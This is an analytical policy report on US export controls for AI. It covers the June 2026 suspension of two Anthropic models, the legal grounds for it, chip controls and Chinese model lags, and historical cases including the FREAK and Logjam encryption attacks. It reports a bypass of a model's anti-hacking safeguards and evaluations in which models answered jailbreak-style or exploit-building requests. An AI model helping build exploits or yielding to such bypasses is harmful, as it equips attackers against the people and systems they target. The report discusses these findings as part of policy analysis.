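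A provider could roughly estimate how many false accounts it misses by running two separate detection methods on the same accounts. Suppose the first finds 60 false accounts, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second method has caught half of the accounts found by the first. If it catches half of all false accounts, there are about 100 in total, of which the two methods together have found 80 and missed about 20. The estimate will be too low if accounts that evade one method also tend to evade the other, as a professional adversary's accounts probably do. Even so, an auditor who could see both lists would know more about evasion than anyone outside the companies does now.

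## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to distinguish between American and foreign users, wherever they were. A provider can block a country using internet addresses and payment details, but Anthropic had no quick way to make this finer distinction. It therefore switched off two models for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, but some of its effects lasted longer.

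### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

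Accounts of what happened next differ. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent its order when that failed. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds when they heard about the Amazon report.

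Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026) reported that Anthropic would need an individual licence to give foreign nationals access anywhere in the world, and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Checking passports might not have been enough to determine who could keep access, because the EAR normally treat a foreigner with US permanent residence like a citizen.

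| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign users; Anthropic shuts the model off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | Licence requirement dropped for listed US institutions |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Available to approved US organisations |
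| By 10 September | No change | EU cybersecurity agency is testing it |

### Whether the government lifted everything

Lutnick announced on 30 June, without qualification, that the controls in the June letter "are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic also says that the government lifted the controls on both models. But some reports describe the reversal as partial. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* describes the restrictions as "mostly dropped", and S&P Global (2026) says the agency "partially reversed" them.

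The confusion probably arose because Mythos 5 remained hard to get. Anthropic restored it only to the US organisations the government had approved on 26 June, and said it was working with officials to add other American and foreign partners. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public, so part of this restriction was its own policy.

The government also kept some influence. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed. A company in that position might well consult Washington before giving a foreign agency access, though no rule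 required it to.

### The legal grounds

The department acted through an is-informed letter, which let it bind one company without issuing a regulation. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, republished by Mondaq, the letter cited two grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (US Code numbering), authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

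The second ground fits the government's stated fear but not the scope of its order. The provision concerns particular countries, whereas the order also covered a Norwegian in Oslo. The government could reply that users of a hosted model can falsify their location, so a Chinese agency might pose as a Norwegian company. This is the usual argument for refusing unverifiable users, and it has some force, but the same agency could also pose as an American company, and the order did not apply to American users.

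Mayer Brown also questions whether a model is something the law can control. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter identified no item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered some model weights, but BIS had never treated a model itself as controlled technology.

Treating access as an export was also new. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that export controls regulate transfers across borders, whereas the leading American models stay in the United States and users around the world access them remotely. BIS had earlier advised that remote computing was not an export, provided the user received no technology or source code.

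An answer containing controlled technical information could still count as an export under older rules. The June letter went further and controlled access regardless of what the user asked for, so a French teacher planning lessons with Fable 5 needed the same licence as an intelligence officer looking for flaws in a bank's software.

Mayer Brown sees two ways to read the precedent. The broad reading is that any company that offers AI over the internet to foreign customers, or employs foreigners to maintain it, could need licences. The narrow reading is that BIS was concerned only with what these models could contribute to cyberattacks. The firm suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for models of concern, using an existing category for newly controlled items. Developers could then tell in advance whether a model was likely to need a licence.

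Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Because the government has withdrawn the order, a court may conclude that it has nothing left to decide. The legal question would then probably stay open until BIS sent another such letter.

### The trusted partners

Lutnick's second letter, of 26 June, exempted the organisations listed in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, all American companies, agencies and other institutions. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

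For these organisations, the government had replaced a nationality test with an employer test. A German engineer at a listed American bank could now use Mythos 5, but one at Germany's cybersecurity agency could not. The employer test is much easier to apply because a company already knows who works for it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The odd result was that for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use the less guarded Mythos 5 but not the safer Fable 5.

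Thomas and colleagues report much criticism that the choice of partners was unfair and opaque. The objection seems right if one compares the annex with developers' own trusted access programmes. Applicants to those programmes generally know what they have to show, but the government published no criteria for the annex, and Lutnick could change the list at any time. A foreign hospital with excellent security could do little except ask Anthropic to apply for a licence.

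The government had some reason to want a say in the selection. According to Semafor, US officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If the concern was justified, Anthropic's vetting had missed something. Semafor did not report what the link was or whether it had led to any misuse.

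NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. But on the day of the second letter, OpenAI, which had a better relationship with the administration, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. This makes a purely political explanation less likely, although Anthropic received a legal order rather than a request.

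### Who lost access

American customers were among the first to lose Fable 5, although the order did not apply to them. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic objected to the recall of a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those people had no access to the model for 19 days.

The effect on defenders in allied countries is harder to establish. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says they were among those cut off, and that the European Union lost access days after Anthropic had offered it. Canada's national cybersecurity centre had received access to Mythos just over a week before the order, according to BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*, and in early July it was unclear whether Canadian organisations had regained access.

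These reports often do not specify which Mythos model they cover. CPO Magazine describes a 2 June expansion of Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in some 15 countries, but that expansion was for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order affected none of its other models, so partners that already had the preview should have been able to keep using it even if they lost the newer version.

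The delay for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had more than one cause. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic first proposed access in late May and the two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of that access. The American order complicated those talks, but ENISA might not have been using the model in June even without the order.

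By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. The British government's AI institute, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, did not receive 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Glasswing had by then grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO. Foreign defenders could therefore gain access, but some were a version behind more than two months after the licence requirement had ended.

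### What customers and governments did next

By 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* counts more than 100 senior American and allied signatories within a week and describes allied governments' reactions as mixed.

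European officials told Semafor that they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Still, governments seem to have put more effort into getting access to American models than into moving away from them. Chatham House describes attempts at the G7 to negotiate a scheme for trusted partner countries, and ENISA kept negotiating until it got access to Mythos 5. The European Commission is also preparing a plan for structured access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, due by the end of 2026. The plan and platform would help Europe examine models built by others but would not provide replacements for them.

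It is unknown whether ordinary customers moved to other suppliers, and Anthropic's posts include no figures on where its users went. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports warnings from investors and technology leaders that the freeze gave Chinese developers time to catch up, but these are opinions.

Any shift in those weeks may have been small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so probably few businesses depended on it, and the easiest replacement was another Anthropic model such as Opus 4.8. Total traffic for June would also be hard to interpret, because Americans lost the model when everyone else did. A better measure would compare how many foreign and American business customers returned in July and how much each group then used the model. If the order had damaged foreign trust specifically, foreign customer numbers and usage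 should have recovered more slowly.

### Time gained and confidence lost

The case for the suspension is that it gave the government and Anthropic time to prepare. The official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

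The suspension may have removed little danger. Anthropic had shut out all users, so nobody could evade the order by faking a nationality, and the net harm reduction depended only on whether attackers could use other models instead. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results as those in the Amazon report. If so, an attacker lost nothing by switching, and r was close to zero for that kind of misuse. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome of these tests, but others can repeat them fairly easily because most of the models are public.

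Supporters can answer that the order protected against a more serious bypass. Nobody had found a technique that defeated Fable 5's safeguards in general, but someone might have found one during those weeks and gained capabilities that no substitute could match. The suspension would have prevented that harm entirely while it lasted. However, defenders also lost access to the model, which was a serious drawback.

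It is also unclear why building a classifier required a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic could have trained it while the old safeguards were running, as developers commonly do when researchers report a weakness. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and passes them to an older model. Lutnick's public announcement cited the models' diversion risks and the work with Anthropic, but did not mention any improvement in the federal government's own defences.

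The government gained bargaining power. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for new models in the president's June executive order, S&P Global reported. This may be the suspension's most lasting benefit to the government. But foreign customers could conclude that their access was unreliable, since they had seen that a letter to one company could end it on a Friday evening.

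For most businesses, arranging a second supplier is probably more sensible than leaving. Suppose a foreign company would lose $100,000 for each day without its model, and estimates a 5 per cent chance each year of another 19-day suspension. Its expected loss is $95,000 a year, so a standby that removed the whole loss would be worth up to $95,000 a year. If the company is worried about the US government rather than Anthropic, a second American supplier offers limited protection, particularly since the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. The standby would more likely be an open-weights model or a foreign service.

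Chatham House is more concerned about security cooperation, arguing that restricting access for foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 gives this argument some support, but nobody has shown that the June order caused an ally to miss a particular flaw or fail to repair it.

### Oversight and legislation

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. It also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process the statute requires before identifying an emerging technology.

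Kessler gave a partial answer at the July hearing. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters do not need the approval that licence applications do. That explanation is more convincing for the military intelligence ground than for the power over emerging technologies, which comes with the procedure the members had asked about. Kessler also said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for its technical assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at the center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view only after the order.

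Representative Michael McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) in May 2024. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act to let the government control AI systems that pose serious security risks, including those that could substantially help with cyberattacks. This would have removed much of the doubt about whether a model can be a controlled item. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The separate Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has yet to pass, addresses whether access counts as an export. An order like the one of 12 June would have a secure basis only if the law settled both questions.

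## Whether restrictions slow their targets or speed up substitutes

Chinese AI models are several months behind American ones. Defenders of the chip controls often cite this lag as a sign that the controls work, while critics often cite how short it is as a sign that the controls have failed or have pushed China into making its own chips sooner.

### Two claims that can both be true

One claim is that the controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power, and therefore weaker AI on a given date, than they would otherwise have had. Another is that the controls lead China to develop an adequate replacement for American chips sooner. Both would be true if the controls halved China's computing power for eight years but also made it self-sufficient in chips in year 8 instead of year 15. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within five years might accept that trade-off, while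 someone who expects them in twelve years probably would not.

If the controls slow China, its developers should report shortages, and their lag behind American companies may widen as those companies build larger data centres. If the controls speed up substitution, Chinese chip output should grow faster than it would have without them, and buyers should stay with domestic chips even when better American ones are on sale again. Chinese chipmakers' rising share of their home market fits both claims, because cutting Nvidia's sales raises every other company's share even if none of them makes more chips.

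A seven-month lag is consistent with both claims. If the lag would have been two months without the controls, they have set China back five months. If it would have been seven anyway, because a follower can copy what a leader has to discover, the controls have made no difference to it. If it would have been nine, they have helped China catch up, perhaps by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Choosing between these possibilities requires an estimate of what the lag would have been without the controls, which no benchmark can measure.

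### How far behind Chinese and open models are

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the best Chinese and American models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

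Other evaluators measure how far open-weights models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and its analysis of an earlier period put it at three. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, which covers only hacking skills, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

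| Evaluator | Model and test | Comparable model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general index | Best closed models | 4 months |

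Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with models only two months old. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It scored 44 per cent against 60 on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and can choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, and outsiders cannot repeat its private tests.

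The length of the task also matters. GLM-5.2 did relatively well on the British institute's 70 short exercises, but less well on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task.

How far a single model appears to lag can depend on the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older, on a commercial index from the company Artificial Analysis. But Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60 on that index when GLM-5.2 scored 51.

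A lag in months can also make a large difference in ability look small. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 1,260. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

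These figures are all too imprecise to put much weight on a difference of two months. Epoch scores the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, so the gap between two models should be more certain than either score.

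All these lags also measure how old a closed model was when an open one matched it, not how long open models will take to match today's best. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had recorded, and the institute warns that its lag does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Open models had not done so by July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model than GLM-5.2, reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

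Short lags nonetheless matter for Commey's model of withholding, which assumed that adversaries and defenders both wait more than a year on average for a substitute. If a good enough open model appears after six months, both can download it the same day, and withholding gives neither an advantage over the other.

### How many chips China can make

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap between models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

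Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, estimates 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027, even though it deliberately assumed very high output of two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. The Hudson Institute, which also supports the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, or between 1 and 2 per cent. These estimates rest on similar public information, so they are not fully independent, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that Huawei is far behind.

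Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Epoch thinks that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could remain around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. As memory production grows, Huawei's weaker processors become the main limit, and Epoch expects them to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

Controls on chipmaking machines explain much of this. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) tries to work out what would have happened without them. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest chip patterns, in 2019, but American pressure on the Netherlands stopped the sale. The article argues that with that machine and the orders likely to follow, SMIC would probably have become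 the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Nobody can confirm this scenario, but the planned purchase it starts from was real.

Controls on chips and on chipmaking machines have opposite effects on substitution. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on the machines limits what Huawei can sell them. A government that banned only the chips would run a much greater risk of building up its rival.

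### Whether the controls created Huawei's market

Nvidia claimed 95 per cent of the Chinese AI-chip market before the controls. Its share was 55 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. In the first half of 2026 its share was 34 per cent, and it shipped 678,000 chips to Huawei's 572,000, according to IDC figures reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

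Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent in a year, or about 530,000 chips. Huawei's had risen by at most about 270,000, enough to replace about half of the lost chips but less of the lost computing power, because Huawei's chips are weaker. IDC's figures imply that total shipments grew by only about 5 per cent. But they also show that at least one official forecast was too low. Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would produce 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and by IDC's count it shipped more than 300,000 in the first half alone. Some of those may have contained parts that TSMC had made earlier for a shell company, so shipments are an imperfect guide to what Chinese factories can make.

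The best evidence that restrictions speed up substitutes is what happened after Washington relaxed them. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report, says that the American restrictions on the H20 in 2025 alarmed Beijing, which began pressing companies to buy domestic chips. By the time Nvidia could sell the much better H200, its Chinese sales came to less than 1 per cent of its data centre revenue. Eric Xu, the head of Huawei, concedes that Chinese chips are less powerful but says their supply is assured. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

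But companies in China need their government's approval to import even the permitted Nvidia chips, so low sales do not show that they prefer Huawei's. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014. The controls did not create that policy, but they have probably made it more urgent and made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips.

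### Good models on fewer chips

Chinese companies say they are short of chips. Xu admits that Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand at home. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after the success of its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. Its founder had already complained about the bans. A senior executive at Tencent's cloud business warned in 2025 that shortages could limit the supply of AI services or raise their cost. Companies have reasons to complain of a shortage, which excuses a weak product and may attract state support, but those that want investors also have reasons to keep quiet about it.

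Media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips sat unused seem to contradict this. An article in AI Frontiers suggests that state-owned companies bought many of the chips and ran the data centres badly. If so, a developer could still lack a large, reliable cluster while thousands of chips sat idle in small ones. The article concludes that the controls had done little to slow improvements in Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to serve those models to many users.

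Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) offer one explanation in *Whack-a-Chip*, where they examine the published code of Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent language model. Tencent states in the model's documentation that it trained the model on H20s, which were then legal to export. The code is consistent with this because it uses a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with its A100 generation, and a way of linking chips that Nvidia offers only on data centre products.

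Tencent got more out of these chips through software. It built the model from many specialised parts, so that each calculation used only some of them, and stored numbers less precisely to save memory and time. It also split the model across many chips. Gupta and colleagues argue that such techniques undermine any control based on a chip's rated performance, and that regulators who ban one chip after another will keep facing new workarounds.

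Their example is somewhat stronger than they make it, because the H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), not the three-quarters they describe, although its larger memory makes up for some of the difference. Their conclusion that hardware controls are futile is harder to accept. American developers can use the same techniques on better chips, so the techniques reduce what anyone needs to build a given model without closing the gap between two developers who both use them. Hunyuan-Large also did well against other open models of the time, which is a lower standard than the best closed ones. A supporter of controls could answer that Washington had simply set the limit too high.

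A rough calculation helps explain how a wide gap in chips can coexist with a narrow gap in models. Suppose the leading developers increase the effective computing power behind their best model tenfold every year, counting both hardware and better methods. A developer with a quarter of the leader's effective computing power would reach the leader's current level about seven months later (log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6 years). With a twentieth, it would be 16 months behind. The measured lags of four to eight months would correspond to having roughly a half to a fifth of the leader's effective computing power.

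China's overall disadvantage in chips is larger than that, but its developers can concentrate their chips on a few models. They can also learn from American papers, train on the answers of American models and use smuggled or rented chips. All of this would shorten the lag even if computing power still mattered. The tenfold rate is only an assumption, and if the rate were slower, the same lag would imply a smaller disadvantage.

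### What the controls did to innovation

If the controls reduce American suppliers' sales, those suppliers may spend less on research, making it easier for substitutes to catch up. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested part of this. It used supply-chain data to compare American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls with suppliers that had no such customers.

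The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover. The study found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries. Their shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the return expected from market movements, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. This is good evidence that the controls were costly for American companies and gave Chinese competitors an opportunity to supply customers beyond the intended targets. The study does not measure whether those competitors then produced anything better, and share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

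The feared damage to research has been harder to find. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, looked at about thirty leading chip firms and found no clear evidence of it. With so few firms and only about two years of data since October 2022, the study could detect only a large effect. The boom in AI spending also began within weeks of the first controls and could easily have hidden any damage.

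The clearest recent test of whether restrictions provoke innovation in the countries they hit comes from China, which cut its exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics, around 2010. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues identified patents related to rare earths and compared industries that depend heavily on these metals with those that do not. After the restrictions, innovation and exports outside China surged in the dependent industries. The response was strong because these industries could not easily replace the metals and had to learn to use them better, much as Tencent did with its H20s.

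The parallel with chips is imperfect because the firms that responded were in countries with open access to the world's best machinery, whereas Chinese chipmakers have to innovate without it. A rise in Chinese patents after 2022 might be more direct evidence, but it could reflect subsidies instead of better chips, because local governments in China have long paid companies to file patents.

### Satellites

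In 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its munitions list, after finding that American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. Foreign customers then needed State Department approval for any satellite with American parts, even if a European company had built it. The European manufacturer Alcatel began advertising satellites as free of American parts, and China launched several of them.

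American companies' share of world revenue from making satellites fell from roughly 60 to roughly 40 per cent between the late 1990s and the following years. It is hard to say how much of that fall the stricter export rule caused, because investment in telecommunications collapsed after 2000. In late 2014, after Congress changed the law, the government moved most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export rules, except those bound for China.

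Designing out the American parts was harder than the advertising implied. In 2013 it emerged that some satellites marketed as free of controlled American components had contained them, because a supplier had misclassified the parts. Thales Alenia Space then stopped offering the product line.

The satellite case resembles AI in that an unreliable supplier gave customers a reason to look elsewhere. But Europe already had capable satellite makers that were free to sell to China, while no company outside American influence makes an AI chip as good as Nvidia's. The Netherlands and Japan have also joined in restricting chipmaking machines. AI models are closer to the satellite case than chips are, since a foreign business that distrusts American providers can already download a Chinese model.

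### Centrifuges

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Exporting countries have long tried to stop their spread by controlling exports of special steels, carbon fibre and precision parts. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp studied the history of centrifuge programmes and concluded that these controls had done much less than their supporters thought. Small teams of engineers with fairly ordinary tools had repeatedly built a simple early type of centrifuge, often with little foreign help. The controls covered what a country needs to build advanced centrifuges, but the early type can enrich uranium well enough for a bomb. Kemp argued that governments should therefore pay more attention to why countries want nuclear weapons.

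This history is a poor match for cutting-edge chips, because no small team could build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in a workshop. But Kemp's point about old machines applies to anything that requires a fixed level of ability. A bomb needs a certain amount of enriched uranium, and slow centrifuges will eventually produce it. Slower chips can likewise eventually train a model that reaches a given level, even while better chips train something more advanced.

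Whether a lag protects anyone depends on what the user needs. A company that sells coding assistants has to keep up with its competitors, so a six-month lag hurts its business. An attacker may need only a model that works occasionally. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. At Kimi K3's rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders to notice failed attempts, so an attacker's chances against a well-defended company should be lower.

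## Whether restriction has raised risk in the restricting country

If smugglers and foreign competitors defeat a restriction, the restricting country may lose little more than sales. The restriction makes that country less safe only if it damages something people there rely on, or leaves attackers better equipped or harder to detect. Such an effect counts as documented if someone has observed the added danger and traced it to the restriction, plausible if the separate steps have happened but nobody has connected them, and speculative if a necessary step is supported only by argument.

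### Encryption that Americans also used

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad. American and foreign programs had to communicate, so the standard for secure web connections (HTTPS) included deliberately weak "export" methods alongside the strong ones. A browser opening a connection lists the methods it supports, and the server picks one. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but the weak methods stayed in the code and many servers kept accepting them.

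*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack called FREAK that exploited this. Someone who can intercept a connection changes the browser's message to request an export method. The server replies with a 512-bit key, short enough to break within hours. The browser should reject this key because it didn't request one, but bugs in several widely used programs, including Apple's and Microsoft's, made them accept it. Many servers reused the same weak key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance and then read and alter the traffic. *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (Virus Bulletin, 2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the key of a website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

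Logjam followed two months later and used a second export method, based on arithmetic with a large prime number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) traces this flaw to the standard itself. The server signs its weak numbers without stating which method they belong to, so the browser treats them as part of a strong one. Most of the calculation needed to break a connection depends only on the prime, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about 70 seconds.

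The FREAK figures in the table come from Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), and the Logjam figures come from Adrian and colleagues. Both sets cover servers worldwide, not only American ones.

| Servers scanned in March 2015 | Vulnerable to FREAK | Vulnerable to Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS servers at the million most popular sites | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
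| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | Not given |

This is documented evidence that an export restriction left a weakness in products used at home. Adrian (2016) concludes in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the regulations directly harmed people using modern encryption. The evidence of actual losses is weaker, since neither research team reports a criminal or a foreign agency using the export methods against anyone. An attacker also had to get between the user and the server, which Virus Bulletin described as impractical for ordinary criminals but quite attractive to a state's spies.

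A defender of the old rules could add that programmers had 15 years to remove the weak methods and did so quickly once they knew of the danger. Later scans by Censys found that the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable to FREAK had fallen from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent. The rules may also have helped American intelligence read foreign messages during the 1990s, though nobody outside the agencies can measure that benefit.

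The idea that AI restrictions could weaken American products in the same way is speculative. When Nvidia made the weaker H20 for China, Americans went on buying stronger chips, so the limit did not weaken their products. A compulsory remote off switch in every chip would be a closer parallel, though no US rule requires one. A flaw in the switch could expose American data centres as well as foreign ones, and might remain long after the policy ended.

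### How readily the substitutes help

A user who can't get an American model can download a Chinese one and use it against any country. How much this matters depends partly on whether the Chinese model refuses harmful requests, which several groups have tested.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model refused most of them, even when testers used published tricks for getting round safeguards. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) but were not worded maliciously. The second result is probably the better guide to misuse, because attackers do not need to state a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

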